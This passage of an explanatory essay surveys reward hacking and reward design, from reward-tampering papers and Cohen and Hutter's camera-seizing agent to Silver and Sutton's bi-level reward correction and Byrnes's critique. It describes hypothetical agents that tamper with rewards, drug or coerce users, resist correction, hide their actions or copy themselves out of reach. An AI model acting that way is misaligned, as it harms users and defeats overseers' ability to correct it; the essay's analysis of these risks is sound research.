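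*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding definition. It starts from a reference policy, which stands for ordinary behaviour, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. This excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as a reward for making the kitchen dirty. Reward hacking then means that maximising the proxy leads to a worse result than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the condition as

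J(π*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the expected return under the true reward, π* is the best policy according to the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy is washing dishes, which has a value of 8. A robot that earns the most reward by stopping people cooking is hacking its reward, because stopping them has a value of −5. A robot that can build the dishwasher is not hacking its reward, because building it has a value of 12. On Skalse and colleagues' definition, the reward is hackable in both cases, because it still ranks hiding dishes above washing them.

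The newer definition fits the everyday meaning of reward hacking better, but it depends on knowing the best-scoring policy, which designers of a capable agent usually do not know. A proxy can also match the true reward in the states the reference policy visits and differ from it enormously in others, and rich environments have more of these unvisited states.

### Tampering with the reward

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with whatever produces the reward. The kitchen inspector, the inspector's report and the computer that stores the report are all part of the robot's environment, so a capable robot could interfere with any of them.

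Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it can feed that program false information. Something like the first kind happened when scientists connected a lever to an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. A self-driving car would be doing the second if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

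Their main example is a small grid world in which a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user will correct the mistake if the robot passes by, but the robot can avoid the user or change the reward settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. A robot that maximises the reward it observes will set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 each and collect both. In another version, the robot can add fake diamonds to its own camera view. It gets the most reward by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area.

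Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to do something if it can do it and doing so would increase the reward it observes. They use diagrams of cause and effect to look for such goals. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to a later reward, the agent has no motive to tamper with the function. A chain shows only that a motive is possible, because an agent that already earned the maximum reward in every situation would gain nothing by tampering.

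Tampering differs from the kitchen robot's other tricks because no honest strategy can outscore it. The better dishwasher beats the other tricks with a score of 12, but if the inspector's report allows scores up to 100, a robot that writes its own report gets 100. If tampering is possible and easy, adding more honest strategies does not help, because the best of them can at most match its score.

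Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its reward even if its designers could measure exactly what they wanted. In a summary for the AI news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera that shows the number to the agent. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that the box sets aside the problem of measuring how good the world is, since any real report might be flawed.

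The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and everything it has seen fits two explanations: the reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between them. Its reward then equals the number on the paper, so it learns that only the camera's reading matters. From then on, it tries to make sure the camera records a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter add that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans", and would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

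The argument assumes that the agent has no strong innate belief about which explanation is right, that it is willing to test both if the test risks little reward, and that it can interfere with its own feedback. The conclusion about human survival also assumes that an agent could gain enough power to threaten it and would beat people in a direct contest. Without these last two assumptions, the result may only be that a kitchen robot forges its reports and stops cleaning.

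### Whether a capable agent would tamper

A trial-and-error learner that has never covered its camera has never received a reward for doing so. If its first attempts usually lower the reward, training will discourage them before the learner discovers a method that works. This gives some protection against simple learners, but less against an agent that plans, because such an agent can predict the result of a trick it has never tried. The world model that long-term goals require could therefore weaken this protection.

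The hosts of Hear This Idea raised a different objection, that trained systems may not want reward. A person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Similarly, rewards during training may make a robot like clean kitchens, and such a robot would have no reason to forge a report that a dirty kitchen is clean.

One answer is that an agent's deeper motive may not matter. If it does well in many unfamiliar games by working out what each one rewards and pursuing it, it is in effect trying to maximise reward. But this does not settle what the agent would do when it first has a chance to cheat, because until then a player who wants to win fairly behaves the same as one who wants only points.

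The objection is also awkward for defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because an agent that refuses to tamper does not maximise reward when tampering would yield the most reward. Defenders could reasonably reply that an agent only needs to pursue reward well enough, and for long enough, to become intelligent. But the designers would then depend on the agent having learned an aim that differs from its reward and happens to be closer to what they want.

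### Designs that remove the motive

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies that make the agent maximise less, and their concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only its next reward. An imitative agent does what a person would do, and a quantiliser chooses at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

These remedies may also weaken the case that reward produces intelligence. A myopic agent that cares only about the next minute has little reason to spend months securing its camera, but it also has little reason to plan or remember. An agent that imitates people may never become more capable than they are.

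Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy, due to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that keeps the agent's long-term goals. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Θₜ be the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, a standard agent plans to maximise the sum of its future rewards,

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

and can therefore gain by changing the settings. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

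Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

which means that it judges every future state by the settings in force now. An agent that currently values diamonds gains nothing from a plan to make rocks count as well. It still pursues a difficult goal over a long period, so the argument that it will need memory, planning and social skill survives.

Whether the agent resists correction depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it will protect its current one, so in the grid world it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its future actions would always follow the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the mistake, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. It could fail if, for instance, the agent had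 reason to change its goals to convince others that it would cooperate.

One remedy for false information is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its camera input. A robot that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens can still know that the goal area is empty. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function interprets wrongly.

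Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to stop ever more capable agents from tampering with it, so they try to remove the motive instead. They left turning the designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later work. They also say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward. A kitchen robot built this way would have no reason to forge its inspection reports, but it would still stop people from cooking if doing so had the highest score.

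## Whether a single number can express what people want

The kitchen robot stopped people from cooking because its reward measured cleanliness but not meals. Its designers could add meals to the reward, but they would have to decide how much cleanliness a meal is worth. Vamplew and colleagues think the problem comes from having to combine everything people want into one number. They propose vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective, so the robot would receive one score for cleanliness and another for meals.

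Silver and colleagues wrote that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. A method that handles several scores can also handle one, but nobody can recover the separate scores from their total.

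### Why keep the scores apart

Some goals put one objective ahead of all the others. A factory might want a machine to be as safe as possible, and use speed only to choose between equally safe options. This is called a lexical order, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. A weighted sum of safety and speed with fixed weights can't reproduce this order in general, because a large enough gain in speed will outweigh a small loss of safety.

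Preferences also change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose designers combine travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one reward. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designers must rewrite the reward and retrain the car. A car that received the four scores separately could learn good policies for many weightings in advance and switch at once to one that uses less fuel. A single reward can do the same if the designers foresee the change. They could give the car the current fuel price as an input, vary that price during training, and subtract the cost of the fuel used from the reward. Separate scores help more when nobody knows which preferences will change, provided that the designers recorded the right scores.

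Vamplew and colleagues also want people to be able to check an agent's choices. They give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory, whose AI system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. A system that scored each objective separately could recognise that it does not know which trade-off people want, and could ask them or shut down safely. If it had to act at once, it could report afterwards which trade-off it had made, whereas a system with one score could report only that its action scored highest. They suggest a review-and-adjust cycle, in which the system learns a range of policies and follows one that fits current preferences. An overseer then reviews the results and corrects the weighting, the training or the list of objectives. They admit that this would not guarantee control of a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

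### Three ways to spend an evening

Suppose the kitchen robot has one evening and two scores, for cleaning and for cooking. It can clean all evening, cook all evening, or do some of each, which wastes time on switching between jobs. A linear weighting multiplies the cleaning score by a weight w between 0 and 1, multiplies the cooking score by 1 − w, and adds the results. With invented scores, the choices look like this:

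| Behaviour | Cleaning | Cooking | Weighted total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all evening | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Cook all evening | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the weight, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so a robot that maximises the weighted total never does some of both jobs. But a household that hates to see either job neglected will judge an evening by the lower of its two scores, and will prefer that the robot do some of both.

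Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version of this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several objectives, then a linear weighting of those objectives also gives that order. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the ranking given by the rule "raise the lower score", except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective always has the lower score. The same limit applies to lexical priority and to counting how many objectives reach a threshold.

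The robot has a fourth option, however, which is to toss a coin each evening and either clean or cook. Over many evenings it averages 5 on both scores, which beats doing some of each. A household that cares about long-run averages should therefore want the coin toss. With equal weights, the weighted total gives 5 to the coin toss and also 5 to cleaning every evening, so it gives the robot no reason to toss the coin. A household that cares about each evening separately gains nothing from the toss, because one job always goes undone. The two households take the lower score at different points:

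min(average cleaning, average cooking) = 5

average of min(cleaning, cooking) = 0

A stronger reply to the case against scalars is to change how the robot is rewarded. Suppose an inspector waits until the end of the evening and gives the robot a reward equal to the lower of its two scores. Doing some of each task gets 4, while only cleaning, only cooking, or tossing a coin to choose between them gets 0. The robot now does what the second household wants, and its reward is still a single number.

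The inspector could even reward the robot during the evening, each time the lower score rises. If the robot has 3 points for cleaning and 2 for cooking, another point for cooking earns a reward of 1 and another for cleaning earns nothing. This reward depends on what the robot has already done, so someone has to keep a record. The limits in the example therefore apply to linear rewards that add up step by step without a memory, not to every scalar reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis allows an inspector who keeps a record, since the inspector is part of the environment.

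Most people are risk-averse enough to take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount rate of at least 0.5, a designer cannot turn a Markov reward into a risk-averse version of itself that is also Markov. A reward given at the end could express risk aversion, because the designer can make each extra dollar count for less as the total grows.

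### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the same limits without assuming any list of objectives. Two of them, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, also wrote the reward-is-enough paper. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward Alice gives him. Alice can describe the task in any of three ways:

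- as a set of acceptable policies;
- as a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- as a ranking of sequences of events, such as preferring to reach a goal within thirty steps but accepting a halfway point within twenty.

A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same, highest return and every other policy earns less. It captures a ranking if the returns follow the order the designer specified. Abel and colleagues proved that each way of describing a task includes some tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable.

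A simpler case shows why. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, and can play music or stay silent in each. The household wants music in exactly one room and does not care which. The return from any policy is the kitchen's contribution plus the hall's. Let Mₖ and Sₖ be the contributions from music and silence in the kitchen, and Mₕ and Sₕ the same for the hall. Then

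(Mₖ + Sₕ) + (Sₖ + Mₕ) = (Mₖ + Mₕ) + (Sₖ + Sₕ)

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones. The totals are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. The reward for playing music in the hall would have to depend on whether the robot had played music in the kitchen, and a Markov reward cannot do that unless the robot's current situation includes a record of it.

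Two numbers also solve the problem. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, lets a designer set a minimum for each of several returns. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, earns 1 point for each step with music, and has a discount rate of 0.9. Its return is 0 for silence, 10 for music in both rooms, and about 5.3 or 4.7 for music in the kitchen or hall alone. The designer can require this return to be at least 2, then add a second reward of −1 for each step with music and require its return to be at least −8, which keeps the first return at 8 or below. Miura proved that some set of rewards and minimums always separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as none of the policies is random and no acceptable policy behaves just like an unacceptable one. The number of rewards never needs to exceed the number of unacceptable policies,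 but a large environment can have very many of those.

Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists. It first calculates how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight. A policy's return is the sum of those weighted visits multiplied by the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to earn more than another gives a linear inequality. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires them all to earn the same and to earn more than every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, to find the rewards that give the largest margin. If the margin is above zero, the algorithm returns those rewards. Otherwise, as with the music, no Markov reward works. The running time grows manageably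 with the size of the problem.

They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore go beyond a few contrived cases, but because people do not choose their goals at random, the results do not show how often real tasks lack a suitable reward.

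Defenders of scalar rewards can cite Skalse and Abate's proof that, for any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate still prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. If a reward ranks the ideal kitchen robot first but a dangerous robot above a slow one, training could still produce the dangerous robot.

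### Five conditions on preferences

The examples don't show which preferences a Markov reward can express in general. Bowling and colleagues answered this with five axioms, or conditions, on a person's preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories. A history is a record of everything that happened, and a lottery produces different histories with known probabilities.

| Condition | What it requires |
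|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. |
| Independence | If the person prefers an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
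| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. |

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth is new. Bowling and colleagues proved that a person's preferences satisfy all five if and only if a Markov reward can express them through values of the form

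u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, u is the value of a history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. The numbers have no meaning apart from the preferences they express, so doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged.

The music example breaks the fifth condition. Under that condition, an added first step can shrink or close the gap between two options, but cannot reverse it. In the example, after silence in the kitchen, music in the hall is better than silence, but after music in the kitchen it is worse.

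If a person's preferences meet only the first four conditions, a scalar reward can still express them, though it may depend on the whole history. The reward for step t after history h is u(h·t) − u(h), the amount that the step adds to the value of everything so far. The inspector who pays for each rise in the lower score uses this kind of reward. Bowling and colleagues warn that calculating such a reward generally requires remembering the whole history, so an agent or observer of limited size may be unable to do it.

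Different time scales also call for some memory. Vamplew and colleagues argue that pain and hunger could not share one reward signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, supports the narrower claim that when objectives have different discount rates, no Markov combination of their rewards satisfies a set of reasonable axioms. Suppose the rates are 0.9 and 0.5. Three steps ahead, a point on the first objective counts for about 0.73 and a point on the second for 0.125. Once those steps have passed, an agent with no memory of the past would count both at full value and abandon its earlier plan. Pitis fixes this by adding only one parameter for each objective.

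### Which conditions people might reject

Hardly anyone defends circular preferences, so the dispute concerns the other conditions. One of these, completeness, requires a preference or indifference between any two options. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and mention philosophers who think that happiness and justice cannot be compared. They don't reject scalar rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using them. An agent still has to do something when its options are incomparable. If it uses a scalar reward, its choice depends on a number that the designer more or less made up, and nobody can tell from the number that the designer had no view. Asking a person, as in the parrot example, seems better when there is time.

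Independence rules out the first household's preference for a coin toss. That household is indifferent between cleaning every evening and cooking every evening, since both leave one average at 0, yet it prefers a random mixture to either. No scalar reward can represent this preference, even one that depends on the whole history, because the expected reward from the toss is the average of the rewards for cleaning and cooking and so cannot be higher than both. Independence also excludes the Allais paradox, in which many people choose a certain prize over a slightly risky larger one, but choose the larger one when the same cut in probability makes both prizes unlikely.

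Defenders can often preserve the independence axiom by describing outcomes more fully. If the household cares about monthly totals, the reward can depend on them, and then alternating between the jobs earns the most. A parent with one ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to picking a child, and this fits the axiom if winning the ticket fairly and getting it as the favourite count as different outcomes. But each fuller description makes the axiom less demanding and the reward harder to write.

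Continuity fails when someone gives absolute priority to avoiding an outcome, so that any lottery that risks it, however small the chance, is worse than every safe option. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study this case in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They build on a result from the 1950s that someone whose preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other three classical conditions can still maximise expected value, as long as the values are vectors compared in lexical order. In their setting two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else.

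Absolute priorities are the strongest case in principle for vector rewards, but few people may have them. A kitchen robot that carries knives always has some tiny chance of hurting someone. If avoiding injury had absolute priority, the robot would give up any amount of cooking for the slightest reduction in that chance, and would probably never pick up a knife. People who say "safety first" but still let the robot cook are giving injury a very high but finite weight, which a single number can express.

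### Whether animals have one reward

Vamplew and colleagues argue that if intelligence needs several rewards, animals should have evolved to have them, and they think this happened. Animals have separate drives instead of a single goal of reproduction, and even the drive for salt has several signals, from the taste buds, the gut and sensors that track the blood's concentration. They describe the brain chemical dopamine, which looks like a candidate for a single reward, as mostly signalling the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and say that it does so for many kinds of goal. A region at the front of the brain may convert different rewards to something like a common scale, but the conversion changes with the animal's needs, so food counts for more when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty.

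A changing exchange rate is still compatible with a scalar reward. The squirrel's body counts as part of the environment, so one fixed rule can give a high reward for water when the squirrel is thirsty and a low one when it is not. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, oppose the scalar view of animals but concede that having many drives does not defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them.

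They base their argument on the form that drives take. Temperature, salt and water have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep each one within bounds and gains nothing by maximising it. Their example is an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its average risk below a set limit. Its best policy may be to forage on a random half of occasions, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one best policy without randomness. Like those of the household that wants a coin toss, this animal's preferences violate the independence axiom.

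The argument depends on whether animals really have limits on average risk. A squirrel's death is a single event that ends its future reward, so an ordinary scalar reward already gives it a reason to stay well inside its limits. Hamidi and Deacon also cite recent findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward, and that several separate pathways from the body feed into the dopamine system. These findings suggest that brains keep several signals apart, but a single reward might still describe what the signals achieve together.

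Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as organisms did through evolution, and that this weakens their case against the hypothesis as a theory. They also agree that a scalar reward is enough for learning, imitation and a basic use of language. They still object on practical grounds that designers who can supply separate rewards should not wait for an agent to develop its own.

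### From a reward that exists to one that a designer can write

A theorem that a suitable reward exists does not help a designer who cannot find it. Skalse and Abate show that any single policy is optimal under some reward, but this is of little use to the kitchen robot's designers, who would have to know what the robot should do in every situation to find that reward. The algorithm from Abel and colleagues needs a complete model of the environment and a precise statement of the task. Bowling and colleagues' method builds a reward from a person's preferences, but those preferences must be consistent over every possible history.

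Rich environments make this harder because designers cannot foresee everything in them. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. If designers know that a house has a cellar door that locks from the outside, they can penalise the robot for entering the cellar. In the next house the robot may get trapped on the balcony instead, so designers have to find the traps in each house before they can write a suitable reward for it.

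Small additions can also change a goal by accident. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. Abel and Ho list several ways to express goals that capture more than a Markov reward can, including constraints, lexical priorities and small programs that calculate rewards. Some of these can't use the efficient algorithms that make Markov rewards attractive.

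Vector rewards, which score each goal separately, remove part of the difficulty. A separate score for meals would show that the robot had stopped people from cooking. It would not reveal the dirty dishes in the cupboard, because the cleanliness score itself would be wrong. Somebody would also still have to decide how to combine the scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is in practice too complex to write down exactly, so agents always pursue a proxy. A household may have perfectly consistent preferences about its kitchen, which means some reward expresses them, and still not know how many points the robot should lose for dropping a clean fork.

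## The proposal to correct rewards as agents learn

Designers who cannot write the right reward in advance could start with a rough one and correct it as the agent learns. Silver and Sutton, two of the four people who proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis in 2021, suggest this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) as a way to steer the sort of agent that "Reward is enough" described. They repeat the hypothesis, but concede that pursuing one simple signal does not, on the face of it, produce an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They thus treat ability and intended behaviour as separate problems, and sketch a solution to the second.

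### Rewards measured from consequences

Chatbots are trained partly to give answers that human experts rate highly. Silver and Sutton call these ratings human prejudgement, because the expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who rates a cake recipe this way has not tasted the cake. Silver and Sutton would rather use a grounded reward, which measures the effects of the agent's actions on its environment. This reward can still come from a person, since someone who eats the cake and reports on it is part of the environment. It can also come from measurements, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming.

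Their main reason is that an agent that learns to please an expert will not learn a method the expert underrates, so the expert's judgement limits the agent's ability. Their example of a system that got past this limit is AlphaProof, which DeepMind built for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The program accepts any valid proof, however odd it looks to a mathematician.

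Proof checkers and board game results reward exactly what the designers want. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded on closed problems with precise rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems with vague ones. For open-ended problems, they suggest signals such as profit, sales, likes and exam results. These signals are grounded in measured consequences, but they are proxies for what the designers want. Grounded rewards correct for consequences that an expert fails to foresee, but not for consequences that nobody measures. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam results can teach to the exam.

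### Two levels of learning

The proposed remedy for bad proxies is to keep changing them. A user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness". A reward function, which could be a neural network, takes in the request and the agent's observations, picks out measurements that bear on the goal, and combines them into one number. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number. Meanwhile the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward function in response. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. In symbols, the two levels are

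lower level: π_w = the policy with the highest expected return under the reward r_w

upper level: choose w to maximise F(π_w)

Here w stands for the adjustable settings of the reward function, and F is the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy.

Silver and Sutton's fitness agent uses heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose that its reward is a weighted sum of the fall in resting heart rate (in beats per minute), the extra sleep (in hours a night) and the extra steps (in thousands a day). The agent can recommend one of three plans, and the numbers are invented:

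| Plan | Heart rate fall | Extra sleep | Extra steps | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 3, 0.5 | User's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Long walks late at night | 4 | −1 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Early nights only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

With equal weights, the agent recommends the late walks, and the user is exhausted. The upper level responds to the low satisfaction by raising the weight on sleep to 3 and cutting the weight on steps to 0.5. Moderate exercise now scores highest, and satisfaction rises from 3 to 8, without anyone having to know the right weights beforehand. The user might answer a question once a month while the agent learns from measurements all day, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to support a great deal of independent learning.

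They add in a footnote that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's only real reward, with the weighted sum as a tool for obtaining it. Read that way, the scheme fits the 2021 hypothesis, since the agent again maximises a single number. It also moves the intent–reward gap up a level, because the proxy becomes the satisfaction the user reports instead of the step count.

### The safety case and its caveats

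Silver and Sutton give three reasons why learning from experience might make agents safer. First, such an agent notices changes around it. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. Second, people can correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. Third, physical experience takes time. Even a drug that an AI designs has to go through trials, and this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

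The first argument requires the agent to be motivated to avoid causing distress, as well as able to notice it. A good poker player can notice an opponent's distress without wanting to relieve it. The agent will stop upsetting people only if its reward or learned aim treats their distress as bad, so the first argument depends on the second.

The third argument is in some tension with the second, because if a plan's effects take months to appear, so do the complaints that would correct the reward. Delays also slow an agent only where it has to wait for the physical world, and AlphaProof produced its 100 million proofs without any such wait.

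Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They compare correcting an agent's reward to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, and they say that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver described the same idea and said that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers".

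### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025) replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like reinforcement learning agents. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely route to powerful AI, but he thinks no one knows, even in outline, how to make them care about people.

He begins with unwanted ways an agent could score well on the measurements. It could earn a high fitness reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise, attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drugging the user to sleep. An agent given five years to teach someone Spanish could steal money to hire tutors or threaten the examiner.

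Adding two of these plans to the invented example shows why reweighting may not help. Suppose the paint shaker adds 50,000 steps and changes nothing else, while drugging the user lowers the heart rate by 5, adds 6 hours of sleep and removes 4,000 steps. With the corrected weights, the shaker scores 25 and the drug scores 21, against 5.5 for moderate exercise. If the weight on steps is set to zero, the shaker scores nothing, but the drug scores 23. If sleep is removed too, only heart rate is left, and the drug still scores highest. As long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero, one of the two tricks outscores all three legitimate plans. Byrnes makes this point about a reward function with a hundred adjustable numbers, calling the space of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that if every setting leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever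 way of choosing among them is no use.

The user's feedback is supposed to rule out such plans, since people dislike being drugged. Byrnes answers that an agent can get better feedback by forcing the user to give a good report or changing them so that they show more signs of happiness. The same objection applies to the footnote's version, in which feedback is the only reward.

A defender can point out that a neural network need not be a weighted sum. It could cap the step count at a believable number, or give no credit for sleep that came with other signs of sedation. Byrnes expects the agent to find another loophole each time, and he invites anyone to write down a reward function so he can show how an agent would game it. His challenge is fair, but the snake-pit argument also depends on how much the agent can do. A fitness app that can only send messages cannot drug anyone, and its best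 available plan may well be an honest one. But Silver and Sutton are describing "truly superhuman agents", so Byrnes can reasonably assume an agent that can do more.

### Whether correction keeps working

Byrnes accepts that correcting rewards works today. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to collect points by driving its boat in circles, even while the boat was on fire. Programmers can switch such an agent off, change the reward and train it again. Silver and Sutton's upper level would in effect automate this loop. Byrnes expects the loop to produce impressive and profitable agents for quite a while, and then to fail abruptly when an agent becomes good enough at planning to work around correction as it would any other obstacle. He compares this to a person packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The agent might hide what it was doing, or copy itself somewhere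 its programmers could not reach.

Silver and Sutton want their agent to have a world model that predicts the user's future heart rate, sleep and conversation. An agent that foresaw a complaint could avoid giving the user cause to complain, as they hope, or it could stop the user from voicing the complaint. Their sketch is not detailed enough to determine which would earn more reward. Everitt and colleagues showed in a grid world that an agent's response to correction can depend on whether it plans as though its current reward function will not change. The 2025 chapter does not specify whether Silver and Sutton's agent would plan this way.

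The gap between an agent's rewards and its aims adds a further difficulty, because an agent that plans ahead judges a plan by its own learned estimate of the reward, and the actual reward arrives only afterwards. Byrnes's example is again a person who refuses an enjoyable drug, and who may even take medicine that stops it from feeling good. Someone who had designed that person's rewards would see the person as having edited them. The reward that follows a plan will usually correct a mistaken estimate, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent elsewhere or to rewrite the reward function.

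Byrnes also thinks that a friendly manner would be poor evidence about these agents' motives. Language models first learn to predict human text, so they pick up human habits directly. An agent that learns from experience might watch a man queue for ice cream and learn that queueing leads to ice cream, without acquiring any wish to respect queues. Byrnes concludes that if such an agent seemed nice, it would almost certainly be pretending. The argument justifies much less confidence than that. It rests on how the algorithms work and on a comparison with human sociopaths, and an agent trained for years among people who punish pretence might turn out differently. The argument does show that we can infer little about an agent trained another way from a chatbot's good manners.

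In the comments on his post, Byrnes debated a reader who thought that reward hacking might limit AI capabilities. The reader suggested that AI systems doing research might learn to write papers that look good but do not work, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build anything very capable. Byrnes replied that people could use a reward button and press it only once they were sure the work had succeeded. Someone who asks an agent for a billion dollars, for example, can check a bank account. He thought this would be enough to train agents to make money, until one became able to seize the button, but not to train them for AI safety research, where wrong arguments can convince people for years.

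For the reward-is-enough hypothesis, Byrnes's view would mean that late, infrequent rewards can produce great ability without the intended behaviour. If the reader is right instead, the two problems are harder to separate, and progress on ability will require some progress on intent.

Sutton has responded to such worries mostly in general terms. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already fear AIs that "don't even exist yet". According to *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), a report on the Shanghai government's website, he told a conference in the city in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it. Neither remark deals with the paint shaker. Byrnes answers that Sutton reasons confidently about future agents throughout the 2025 chapter and could reason about their motives in the same way.

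### Rewarding thoughts as well as results

Byrnes has since tried to describe a better reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He illustrates the difficulty by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds sensible and the second does not, but in practice they are the same, because only detected lies can be penalised.

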